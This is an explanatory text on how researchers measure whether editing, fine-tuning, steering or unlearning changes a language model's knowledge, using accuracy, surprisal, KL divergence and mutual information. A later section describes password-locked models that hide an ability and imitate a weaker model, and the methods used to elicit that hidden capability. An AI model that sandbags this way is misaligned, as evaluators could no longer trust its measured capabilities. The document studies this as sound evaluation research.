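# Measuring whether an intervention changes what a language model knows: surprisal, KL divergence, mutual information and accuracy

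## What it means for a language model to know something

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, and in learning to predict that text it also learns many facts, such as who wrote a book or which city is a country's capital. Researchers and companies often want to change what a trained model has learned, perhaps to add an event that happened after training, correct an error, or remove someone's private details. An *intervention* is any deliberate change to a model or its input. The *original model* is the model before the change, and the *target fact* is the fact that the intervention aims to add, remove or change.

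An intervention usually changes a model's answers, but it may not change what the model knows. The model can stop giving an answer that is still encoded in its internal computations. It can also start giving a new answer to one question but keep answering related questions as it did before. To tell such cases apart, researchers use accuracy and three quantities from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty: surprisal, KL divergence and mutual information.

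### From prompt to answer

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The right answer is Canberra, and a common wrong one is Sydney, the largest city.

The model first splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, from about a dozen in small models to more than a hundred in large ones. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and then transforms each token's vector separately. The vector that a layer computes for a token is called a *hidden state*. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that the model predicts the next token from only the last layer's hidden state for the last token, so any information about Australia that the model uses in its prediction has to reach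 that vector.

A final matrix converts it into *logits*, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

where $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

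To write text, the program picks a token, appends it to the prompt and repeats the calculation. It can always pick the most probable token (*greedy decoding*) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (*sampling*). A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" in the textbook example rises from 0.44 to 0.59, although the model itself has not changed. Two people can therefore get different answers to the same question from the same model, so a single answer does not establish what the model knows.

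The *answer distribution* is the set of probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers to a question. The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. These are probabilities of particular wordings. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, that is the probability that this word comes next, and the model may give another 0.2 to "The" as the start of "The capital is Canberra". *Are language models rational?* (2024) cautions more generally that a language model's probabilities are not probabilities of propositions and do not correspond to strengths of belief.

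### Where an intervention acts

Interventions enter this path at different places.

- *Editing the weights.* The weights are the stored numbers that the layers calculate with, and an edit overwrites a small, chosen part of them. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) describes work by Meng and colleagues, who found representations of facts inside a model and edited them. The answer to the target prompt changed, and so did the answers to prompts of similar meaning.
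- *Fine-tuning.* The developer trains the model further on new text, which shifts its weights so that it gives the new text a higher probability. Cheaper variants freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in their chapter on the transformer, the standard design for language models.
- *Steering.* The researcher adds a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs. The weights stay as they were, and the effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector.
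- *Added context.* The user puts a statement, an instruction or some examples into the prompt. This changes the tokens, and through them the hidden states, but no weights.

All of these affect the answer distribution, so a change in the distribution doesn't reveal which part of the computation changed. Adding the sentence "Australia has moved its capital to Sydney" to the prompt could produce the same answer probabilities as editing the weights. If the user then deletes the sentence, the unedited model returns to its original probabilities, while the edited model keeps the new ones.

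### Accuracy and four quantities in bits

Suppose the original model spreads its probability over four cities, and a researcher then fine-tunes it to stop answering "Canberra". This example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Answer | Original model ($P$) | After the intervention ($Q$) |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Sydney | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Melbourne | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Perth | 1/8 | 1/8 |

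*Accuracy* is the share of questions a model answers correctly. With greedy decoding, the original model gets this question right and the changed model gets it wrong, so accuracy on this question falls from 1 to 0.

*Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability given to one outcome:

$$s(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and each additional bit means that the probability has halved. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The surprisal of "Canberra" is $-\log_2 \tfrac12 = 1$ bit in the original model and $-\log_2 \tfrac18 = 3$ bits afterwards. The loss that developers minimise in training is the average surprisal of the next token.

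*Entropy* is the average surprisal over all the outcomes, each weighted by its own probability:

$$H(P) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

The original model's entropy is $\tfrac12\cdot1 + \tfrac14\cdot2 + \tfrac18\cdot3 + \tfrac18\cdot3 = 1.75$ bits. The changed model's most probable answer is wrong, but its entropy is also 1.75 bits because it assigns the same four probabilities to different cities. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, regardless of which answer is true.

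*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The KL divergence $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is the average extra surprisal from scoring outcomes with $Q$ when they come from $P$. Here it is $\tfrac12\log_2 4 + \tfrac14\log_2\tfrac12 + \tfrac18\log_2\tfrac12 + \tfrac18\log_2 1 = 1 - 0.25 - 0.125 + 0 = 0.625$ bits. With the two distributions exchanged, $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ is 0.5 bits. This asymmetry is one reason KL divergence is not strictly a distance, and anyone reporting a figure has to say which model's distribution comes first.

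*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the entropy of $Y$ that remains, on average, once $X$ is known. Suppose a user adds one of two notes to the prompt, choosing by the toss of a coin. The note "It is neither Melbourne nor Perth" leaves the original model with 1/2 on Canberra and 1/2 on Sydney. The note "It is not Sydney" leaves it with 1/2 on Canberra and 1/4 each on Melbourne and Perth. Averaged over the coin toss, the answers have the distribution $P$ from the table, with an entropy of 1.75 bits. The entropy is 1 bit given the Melbourne-and-Perth note and 1.5 bits given the Sydney note, so 1.25 on average. The mutual information between note and answer is therefore $1.75 - 1.25 = 0.5$ bits. The surprisal of "Canberra" is 1 bit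 whichever note the user adds, so a researcher who tracked only the right answer would conclude that the notes had done nothing.

Mutual information is itself an average KL divergence. Writing $p(x,y)$ as $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ and cancelling $p(x)$ inside the logarithm gives

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y p(y\mid x)\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)} = \sum_x p(x)\; D\big(p(y\mid x)\,\big\|\,p(y)\big)$$

Mutual information is the average, over the notes, of the KL divergence of the answer distribution with each note from the average answer distribution. In the example, both KL divergences are 0.5 bits, so the mutual information is also 0.5 bits.

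Mutual information is defined between quantities that vary, so there is none between a hidden state and the single fact that Canberra is Australia's capital. We can measure it between hidden states and capitals across a list of many countries, but we can infer little from the result about any one country on the list.

### Three senses of "the model knows X"

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compared five philosophical definitions of knowledge with the practice of language-model research and found that most work on measuring knowledge follows them only loosely. Three senses of the word matter most for judging an intervention.

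In the simplest sense, a model knows X if *the model answers X*. An influential early test gave the model a sentence to complete, such as "The capital of Germany is", and credited it with the fact if it completed the sentence correctly. But a model may complete that sentence with "Berlin" and complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg", an example from Fierro and colleagues. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a stricter standard. It uses four questions about each fact, two in the direct form and two reversed ("Canberra is the capital of which country?" would be a reversed one), and collects eight answers to each. The model *knows* the fact only if more than half of the gradable answers to each question are right.

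Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, score a large set of candidate answers rather than a single answer. They pair correct candidates with incorrect ones and define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the correct candidate scores higher. A model that ranks every correct candidate above every incorrect one has a knowledge score of 1. The definition allows the candidates' scores to come from the model's output probabilities or from its hidden states.

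A model can also know X in the sense that *X can be read from its hidden states*. Researchers usually check this with a *probe*, a small classifier or decoder trained on hidden states without changing the model. They run many labelled examples through the model (say, questions paired with right and wrong answers), save the hidden state from a chosen layer, and train the probe to predict the label from that vector. They then test the probe on questions not used in training. The probe has no access to the prompt, so if it succeeds, the hidden states must contain something that correlates with the label.

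Gekhman and colleagues did this for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (weights), using about 1,700 test questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. A linear probe ranked the candidate answers better than any score based on output probabilities, by a relative 40% on average. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012 (a surprisal of about 6.4 bits). The probe ranked both correct candidates, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones.

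A probe may supply the knowledge it appears to find in the model. It can score well by memorising individual words, which is why researchers also test probes on randomly assigned labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains. It can also learn a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training examples. Herrmann and Levinstein report that, in their earlier work, probes that classified common facts as true or false with over 80% accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". This is less of a concern for the study of hidden answers, because its probe had to rank rival answers to the same question, and a general signal of uncertainty would not help much with that. But the study tested only one wording of each question.

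The most demanding sense is that *the model relies on X in other tasks*. A model that relies on Canberra being Australia's capital should also place the country's parliament there, and should use the fact when planning a visit to a ministry. One of the philosophical definitions that Fierro and colleagues formalise requires the model to give high confidence to the fact and everything that follows from it, and to nothing that contradicts it. Nobody can check everything that follows from a fact, so a more practical definition covers only the relevant consequences. *Inside-Out* explicitly leaves related facts out of scope, so its ranking score does not measure this sense.

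Herrmann and Levinstein apply a similar requirement, which they call *use*, to hidden states. Suppose a probe finds a direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. If the model uses that direction, pushing its hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward the false side should make it more likely to recommend a newspaper for a walk in the rain. If the advice stays the same, the probe may have found something that the model computes but does not use.

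A probe can often read information from a model even when steering along the probe's direction barely changes the model's output. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied the Pythia models, a family of open research models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages of training. At every size, a linear probe could read the target variable almost perfectly from the first stage examined, yet steering along the probe's direction had no meaningful effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and stage. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in a fully trained model, Qwen3 14B, where probes often recovered a term's parent in a hierarchy reasonably well, but the same directions had only weak control over the words the model predicted. A successful probe therefore can't be treated as evidence that a model relies on the information,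 although the model may still use it along a direction other than the one that is easiest to read.

### How one can change without the others

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse all questions about capitals. The model no longer answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, but the training may have altered only the last steps of the computation, and the city may still be readable a few layers earlier. This would be *suppression*, in which the model stops giving an answer that its hidden states still carry. *Removal* would mean that nobody could recover the fact from the model's outputs, hidden states or weights. *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, a page of Oliver's Notes, lists several reasons a model may not give an answer that is readable in its hidden states. A later component may lower the answer's score, the layers in between may never carry it to the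 output, the probability may be spread over many phrasings, or refusal training may divert the response. Surprisal alone cannot distinguish these cases, because it depends only on the final probabilities.

Even without any intervention, a language model can fail to produce many of the facts it has stored. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting a fact as *encoded* if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them under the four-question standard unless they first reasoned step by step. Such reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not directly know. This evidence comes entirely from outputs, so it shows that the right prompt can elicit a fact, but not where in the model the fact is stored. Even so, these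 results make a wrong answer after an intervention weak evidence of lost knowledge, because the intervention may only have made a fact that was already hard to recall slightly harder to recall.

An intervention can also change a model's answer without changing how the model relies on that answer elsewhere. An edit that makes the model name Sydney as Australia's capital, however the question is worded, may leave it placing the parliament in Canberra and sending diplomats there. Fine-tuning on an unrelated subject could instead leave the direct answer intact but damage the model's ability to use it, and a test that asked only for the capital would show no change.

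Hidden states can also change with no visible effect on the answer. In Xun's steering experiments, steering altered the hidden states by construction, but the model's behaviour mostly stayed the same. A researcher who measured only the hidden states would report a success, even though users would notice little or no difference.

### What depends on the difference

Suppose a person asks a company to delete their home address from its model. The company intervenes, samples a thousand answers to questions about the address, and finds it in none of them. The model could still encode the address. In the experiments of Gekhman and colleagues, a thousand samples failed to produce the correct answer to 9% of the questions, even though the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. The researchers supplied the right answer for the probe to recognise, which is easier than producing it, so this doesn't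 mean that a stranger could get the address by asking the model. But somebody with access to the hidden states and a short list of candidate addresses might be able to confirm the right one. Tests of the model's answers therefore cannot show that the company has removed the address.

A developer may apply *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge, and find that the model then fails every question on, say, the production of a toxin. These failures don't show that the dangerous skill is gone for good. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts, on questions that the model usually got wrong. Where the right answer appeared occasionally among many samples, the training made the model give it reliably, without adding any new knowledge. The purpose there was benign, but anyone who holds a model's weights can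 train it further, and a short training run may restore a skill that had fallen to one success in several hundred attempts.

Corrections fail in a more ordinary way, when the model answers a related question using the old fact. Fierro and colleagues give the example of an edit that moves the footballer Lionel Messi to a different team. A successful edit should also change the league he plays in and the country he lives in. Otherwise, the user gets the new club in one reply and the old country in the next, and may have no way of telling which is out of date. A correction should make the model rely on the new fact, including in tasks that never mention it directly, and it matters little whether traces of the old fact remain in the hidden states. This reliance is part of what researchers who implant facts in models call belief depth.

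## Stating the claim and choosing comparison models

The claim that an intervention "changed what the model knows" is too vague to test. Before measuring anything, researchers need to write down which fact should change, which other answers should change with it, which should stay the same, and what result would refute the claim. They also need comparison models, because an intervention can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to the target fact.

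### Fixing the claim before measuring

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, for example (Australia, capital, Canberra). An edit replaces the object, for example changing Canberra to Sydney. The minimum test is whether the model now answers "Sydney", both to the sentence used in the edit and to other wordings of the same question. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for such tests, to separate "superficial wording changes" from a real change of fact. The statements are deliberately false because the original model might already know a true one, and its correct answers would then be wrongly attributed to the edit.

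The next step is to specify what follows from the new fact. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, wrote questions about the consequences of some 5,000 edits. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should also name Prince as Carminowe's sibling and include Carminowe's profession among those of Prince's siblings. It should name Carminowe when asked about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (who is Prince) or of Prince Roger Nelson (his full name). It should still list Tyka Nelson as a sibling and give the same answer as before about who Prince's mother is. The three editing methods in the study could change the target fact but did poorly on most of these related questions.

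It isn't always clear what follows from an edit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of telling a model that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else. The Sydney edit has a similar problem. Parliaments usually sit in the capital, but the Dutch parliament sits in The Hague although the capital is Amsterdam, so a model that keeps Australia's parliament in Canberra hasn't strictly contradicted the edit. A researcher can leave such questions out, or say in the edit that the parliament moved too. Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model from scratch on generated sentences and calculating, from the same data, exactly how probable each fact should be after an edit. The edited model's probabilities consistently differed from the calculated ones.

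An intervention should leave some facts unchanged, and the most informative of these to test are close to the target. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) trained a small Llama model to forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster, then asked it ten harmless questions that contained the word "Challenger". With one unlearning method, the model replied to all ten with gibberish. A test of general knowledge that never used the word would not have detected this. The paper judged the replies against the original model's answers, even where those were wrong, because the intervention should not have changed them. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) also uses the original model as the standard, scoring unrelated facts by how often the edited model predicts the same token. An edit that does nothing gets a perfect score on this test, so *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) disregards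 the score when the edit has mostly failed.

Researchers also have to decide which answers to accept and how to score them. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, compared three scoring rules in common use:

- whether each token of the new answer is the model's most probable next token,
- whether the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one,
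- whether the new answer appears anywhere in the text that the model generates.

On CounterFact, the editing method MEMIT ranked first of four when success meant making the new answer more probable than the old one, but last when every token of the new answer had to be the most probable. Searching the generated text for the new answer can produce false positives. Given the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", one edited model produced a passage about the Italian parliament, which was counted as a success because a later sentence gave De Gasperi's birthplace as Rome. By the same rule, "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney" would count as a success for the Sydney edit. The claim therefore needs to include the list of accepted answers, the scoring rule and the maximum reply length.

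The evidence that would refute a claim depends on the claim. A claim that a correction succeeded is wrong if the model keeps using the old fact in related tasks. A claim that a fact was removed is wrong if anyone can recover it, but failed attempts can't prove the claim, because an untried prompt might still work. The removal claim becomes testable if researchers specify in advance which attempts they will make and what score counts as a recovery. If they choose afterwards, with three scoring rules and half a dozen kinds of question, some combination will probably look like success.

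### Variation across wordings, facts and runs

A model's answer can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions in several wordings, after filtering out paraphrases that changed the meaning. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but up to 23% of the questions received a different grade. On one set of factual questions, GPT-3.5 got 9.1% right in the original wording and 6.8% when graded by its most common result across wordings, but its grade varied with the wording on about 40% of the questions.

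Faghih and colleagues therefore also count the questions that a model answers correctly in *at least one* wording and in *every* wording. The first count matters more for a claim of removal, since one successful wording is enough to obtain the fact. For a correction, the second count matters more because users will word their questions differently. But guessing inflates the first count. A model that picks one of two towns at random for each of five wordings will get at least one right 97% of the time.

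Results also vary with the choice of facts. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. With 100 facts and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Asking about each fact in five wordings gives 500 answers, for which the formula gives 2.2 points. But wordings of the same question are not independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, corrects for this with a clustered standard error. In its simplest form, it adds up the deviations from the average within each fact before squaring them:

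$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score for wording $i$ of fact $c$, and $\bar s$ is the average score. If the model always gets all five wordings of a fact right or all five wrong, the result is 5 points again, as though the researcher had asked only 100 questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the corrected error was three times the uncorrected one.

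The error shrinks when researchers give both models the same questions and analyse the difference question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. Averaging several sampled answers to each question also reduces it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that on a test of 164 programming problems, typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if their results are treated as separate samples. Pairing the questions reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Where the answer is a single token, Miller recommends using its probability directly, which removes the randomness of sampling. Lowering the temperature is not a good substitute, since it can change the average score. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025),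 in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual error bars are generally too narrow and recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones.

None of these error bars covers the randomness of the intervention. Two training runs with the same settings can produce different models, for instance because they process the examples in a different order. For this reason, *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) repeated one unlearning procedure four times with different random seeds. A claim about the method, rather than about one changed model, needs support from several runs.

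### Four comparison models

The obvious comparison is with the original model, and researchers need to run it on every test question, including those they wrote with the edit in mind. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, tested edited models on neighbouring facts, first with plain prompts and then with the edited statement placed in front of each prompt. Adding the statement reduced the score of a model edited with MEMIT from 0.82 to 0.40, but it also reduced the score of the unedited model, GPT-J, from 0.83 to 0.63. Much of the fall therefore came from the prompt, and the damage attributable to the edit is the remaining gap of 0.23. Running the original model can also expose a badly designed test. When Pohl and colleagues scored generated text on the questions from Cohen and colleagues, unedited GPT-J beat all four editing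 methods, partly because some of the questions test whether old knowledge survives, and the unedited model gets those right by design.

A *sham intervention* repeats the procedure without the content that should matter. For fine-tuning, this means the same amount of training with the same settings on neutral text of similar length and format. It rules out the possibility that any such training would have had the same effect. *LUNE* (2025) compared unlearning on examples that contradict the target knowledge with training on randomly chosen, irrelevant examples, and the targeted examples worked better on all four datasets. Researchers have to choose the neutral text carefully, because *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes cases in which further training on seemingly unrelated text restored what a model had apparently forgotten.

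İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, tested whether small programming models can learn from records of failed programs. İşcan trained extra weights on tasks paired with their errors for the real version, and on the same material with the errors assigned to the wrong tasks for a sham version. İşcan decided beforehand that the real version had to beat both the untouched model and the sham. The real version and the untouched model each solved 8 tasks, and the sham solved 10. This doesn't support the claim that the error content helped, but proving that the three are equally good would take a different test.

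For steering, the sham is another vector. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used three kinds: random vectors of the same size as the real ones, vectors computed from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that changed the answers to unrelated prompts by the same KL divergence as the real ones. The real vectors increased the targeted behaviour by 0.124 on average, and all three shams had almost no effect. But random vectors can have a larger effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), strong steering in a random direction lowered the measured outcome by 7 to 8 percentage points. Steering along a probe's direction still moved the outcome by 18 to 34 points relative to the random direction, so the effect was real, but comparing it with an unsteered model would have given the wrong size.

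The sham is irrelevant text of the same length. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, measured how far worked examples in the prompt shifted the hidden states of 12 models, then replaced the examples with random text. The random text alone produced a shift 79% as large in Llama 3.3 70B, but only about 11% as large in Qwen3 32B. Without this comparison, a researcher might mistake the effect of a longer prompt for the effect of its content. Random text differs from real examples in more than meaning, so subtracting its effect only approximately isolates the effect of the content.

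A *retrained reference* is a model trained from scratch without the data that the unlearning targets, so it shows how a model answers when it has never learned the fact. It can still score above zero by guessing some answers or inferring them from the remaining data. An unlearned model that scores well below the reference is probably avoiding the right answer, which would be hard to do without some information about that answer. Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, so researchers use approximations. *Cascade* (2026) uses a model trained only on the part of the test material that should be retained. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) taught two models facts about invented authors, then made them forget some of those facts. Earlier training data could not have contained these authors, so the models from before the teaching show how a model answers with no knowledge of them.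 These models match a retrained reference less exactly because they also lack the facts that the unlearning should have preserved.

The last comparison is with *a model known to have a hidden ability*, and it checks the test rather than the intervention. If a test detects no trace of a fact after unlearning, either the fact has gone or the test is too weak to detect it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, such a model does not *exhibit* the ability but still *possesses* it. They define possessing an ability as exhibiting it in response to some reasonable prompt. (A prompt containing a French–English dictionary would not be a reasonable test of whether a model can translate French words.)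 Researchers can then try to bring out the ability without the password, using the model's score with the password as the target.

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained password-locked models of this kind and a second kind that is harder to unlock, based on a technique called circuit-breaking. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which also uses both kinds, explains that circuit-breaking trains the model's internal representations, not only its output, to differ when the password is absent. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques seemed to help, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever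 possible.

So a researcher who relied on steering would have wrongly concluded that these models lacked the ability. The comparison also needs models that hide nothing, because *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) found that training which restored hidden performance sometimes raised honest models' scores too. Since researchers lock these models deliberately, a test that succeeds on them may still miss knowledge that unlearning has suppressed in another way.

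### An example with invented countries

Nobody knows for certain what an intervention did to a real model's knowledge. With an invented example, we can stipulate what happened and then work out what result each measure would give.

This example uses a large set of invented countries, each with one of two towns, A or B, as its capital. The two are equally common, so someone who knows nothing about a country will guess right half the time. When asked for a capital, the original model names the right town with probability 0.9. It replies with a bare name ("A") with probability 0.95 and a full sentence ("The capital is A") with probability 0.05, independently of which town it names. Its hidden state determines the right town, so anyone who could read that state perfectly would always know the capital.

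Four interventions produce four changed models:

| Model | Names the right town | Bare name | Full sentence | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | fixes the right town |
| Rewording | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | fixes the right town |
| Suppression | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | fixes the right town |
| Removal | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | says nothing about the town |
| Reversal | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | fixes the right town |

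The example simplifies removal by leaving out the weights, which a real claim of removal would also have to cover.

A useful measure should distinguish rewording from the other three interventions, since rewording changes the form of most replies but none of the knowledge. Its ability to do so may depend on whether it scores the whole reply or only the town. Suppression and removal produce identical answers to every question about a capital, so a researcher can tell them apart only by examining the models' hidden states. The reversed model is wrong nine times out of ten, which is worse than guessing, but its answers still depend on which town is right. Accuracy and mutual information may therefore support different conclusions about whether it has lost knowledge.

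## Measuring the right answer: accuracy and surprisal

Accuracy and surprisal both concern only the answer counted as right, which after a correction is the new answer. A researcher has to make several choices before computing either measure, and some of them can make a change in wording look like lost knowledge.

### Three ways to mark an answer

In *multiple choice*, the researcher appends each option to the question and adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens. The model gets the question right if the correct option has the highest total. Alternatively, the researcher lists the options with letters in the prompt and compares the probabilities of the letters. Either way, the model generates no text, so the test takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But it doesn't measure responses outside the listed options, so a model that has learned to refuse a question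 could still get it right.

In *exact match*, a program compares the model's written reply with a list of accepted answers. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a vocabulary test covering many languages, ignores capitals and punctuation. It has separate categories for replies that contain an accepted answer, for synonyms, and for replies spelled similarly enough to pass as an inflected form (a similarity score of at least 75). The spelling rule suits vocabulary better than facts, since "Austria" scores about 88 against "Australia" on the usual formula.

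A *judge*, usually another language model, can instead grade each reply as right or wrong, including replies whose wording nobody listed in advance. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that judges favour long replies and certain styles, and that their verdicts vary when the test is repeated. Many interventions change a model's style, so the style bias could make a change in style look like a change in knowledge.

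These methods can give very different figures for the same model. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, a small English model trained by Janeiro and colleagues got 72% right when they compared the probabilities it gave the options, and 33% when it had to write an answer that exactly matched the correct one. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs to use the same method both times. The format also matters in unlearning tests.

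### Movement that accuracy misses or exaggerates

With multiple choice or greedy decoding, accuracy depends only on which answer is most probable. Suppose a question has two possible answers. If an intervention lowers the probability of the right one from 0.90 to 0.55, accuracy stays at 100%, although the surprisal rises from 0.15 to 0.86 bits. A drop from 0.51 to 0.49 reduces accuracy to 0% but raises the surprisal by only 0.06 bits.

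Averaging over many questions doesn't solve this, because the change in accuracy depends on how many questions were close to the threshold. Suppose an intervention lowers the probability of the right answer by 0.02 on each of 100 two-answer questions. If the original model gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 on thirty of them and 0.8 on the rest, accuracy falls by 30 percentage points. If it gave 0.8 on all of them, accuracy doesn't change.

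The threshold also hides traces of a fact that remain after unlearning. A model that gives the right answer with probability 1/100 and one that gives it with probability 1/10,000 both score 0 under greedy decoding, but the surprisals are 6.6 and 13.3 bits. Drawing many samples removes the threshold, because the share of right answers approaches their probability, but this is a slow way to detect rare answers. At a probability of 1/10,000, a thousand samples will contain no right answer about nine times in ten.

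Accuracy is still useful because users see the model's answers, not its probabilities. A correction that never changes the top answer has failed them, however much it lowers the surprisal of the right answer.

### Scoring an answer by its surprisal

To score an answer $y$ made up of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_\ell$, the researcher ends the prompt $x$ just before the answer and adds up the surprisal of each token given everything before it:

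$$s(y\mid x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{\ell}\log_2 P(y_j\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

Long answers tend to have a higher total surprisal because every token adds to it. A common correction is to divide the total by the number of tokens. *CxMP* (2026), a test of grammatical constructions, does this when comparing sentences. The correction can reverse a ranking. For example, an answer of three tokens with a probability of 1/2 each has a total surprisal of 3 bits, while an answer of one token with a probability of 1/4 has 2 bits. The shorter answer has the lower total, but the longer one has the lower surprisal per token, at 1 bit against 2.

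Length matters less when the researcher compares the same answer in the original and the changed model. The number of tokens is the same in both, so dividing by it changes the size of the difference but not its direction. Whether to divide becomes important again when the researcher compares two different answers.

When a company doesn't give access to its model's probabilities, *CxMP* puts both sentences into the prompt and instructs the model to choose the likelier one. It randomises the order because models may favour one label. This method produces a choice but no surprisal, so a change in the model's preference is visible only if it crosses the threshold that changes the choice.

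A researcher who cares about one particular wrong answer can use the *log-odds* of the right answer $y$ against the rival $r$:

$$\log_2\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(r\mid x)} = s(r\mid x) - s(y\mid x)$$

In the earlier example about Australia's capital, the original model gave Canberra a probability of 1/2 and Sydney 1/4, so the log-odds were 1 bit in Canberra's favour. After the intervention, the probabilities were 1/8 and 1/2, and the log-odds were −2 bits. The log-odds fell by 3 bits because the surprisal of "Canberra" rose by 2 bits and that of "Sydney" fell by 1 bit. Log-odds can also miss a change. They stay the same if an intervention moves the same fraction of each city's probability to a refusal.

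The choice of which wrong answer to compare with the correct one can also mislead. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Each wrong solution followed a false rule, picked at random when there was more than one. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5. With two false rules, it gives each of the two possible wrong solutions 0.25, so the correct solution is more probable than either, even though correct and wrong solutions are equally probable overall.

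Krestnikov therefore also measured the correct solution's share of the probability on all the solutions that the rules could produce:

$$\frac{P(c)}{P(c) + P(f_1) + \dots + P(f_n)}$$

where $c$ is the correct solution and $f_1,\dots,f_n$ are the wrong ones.

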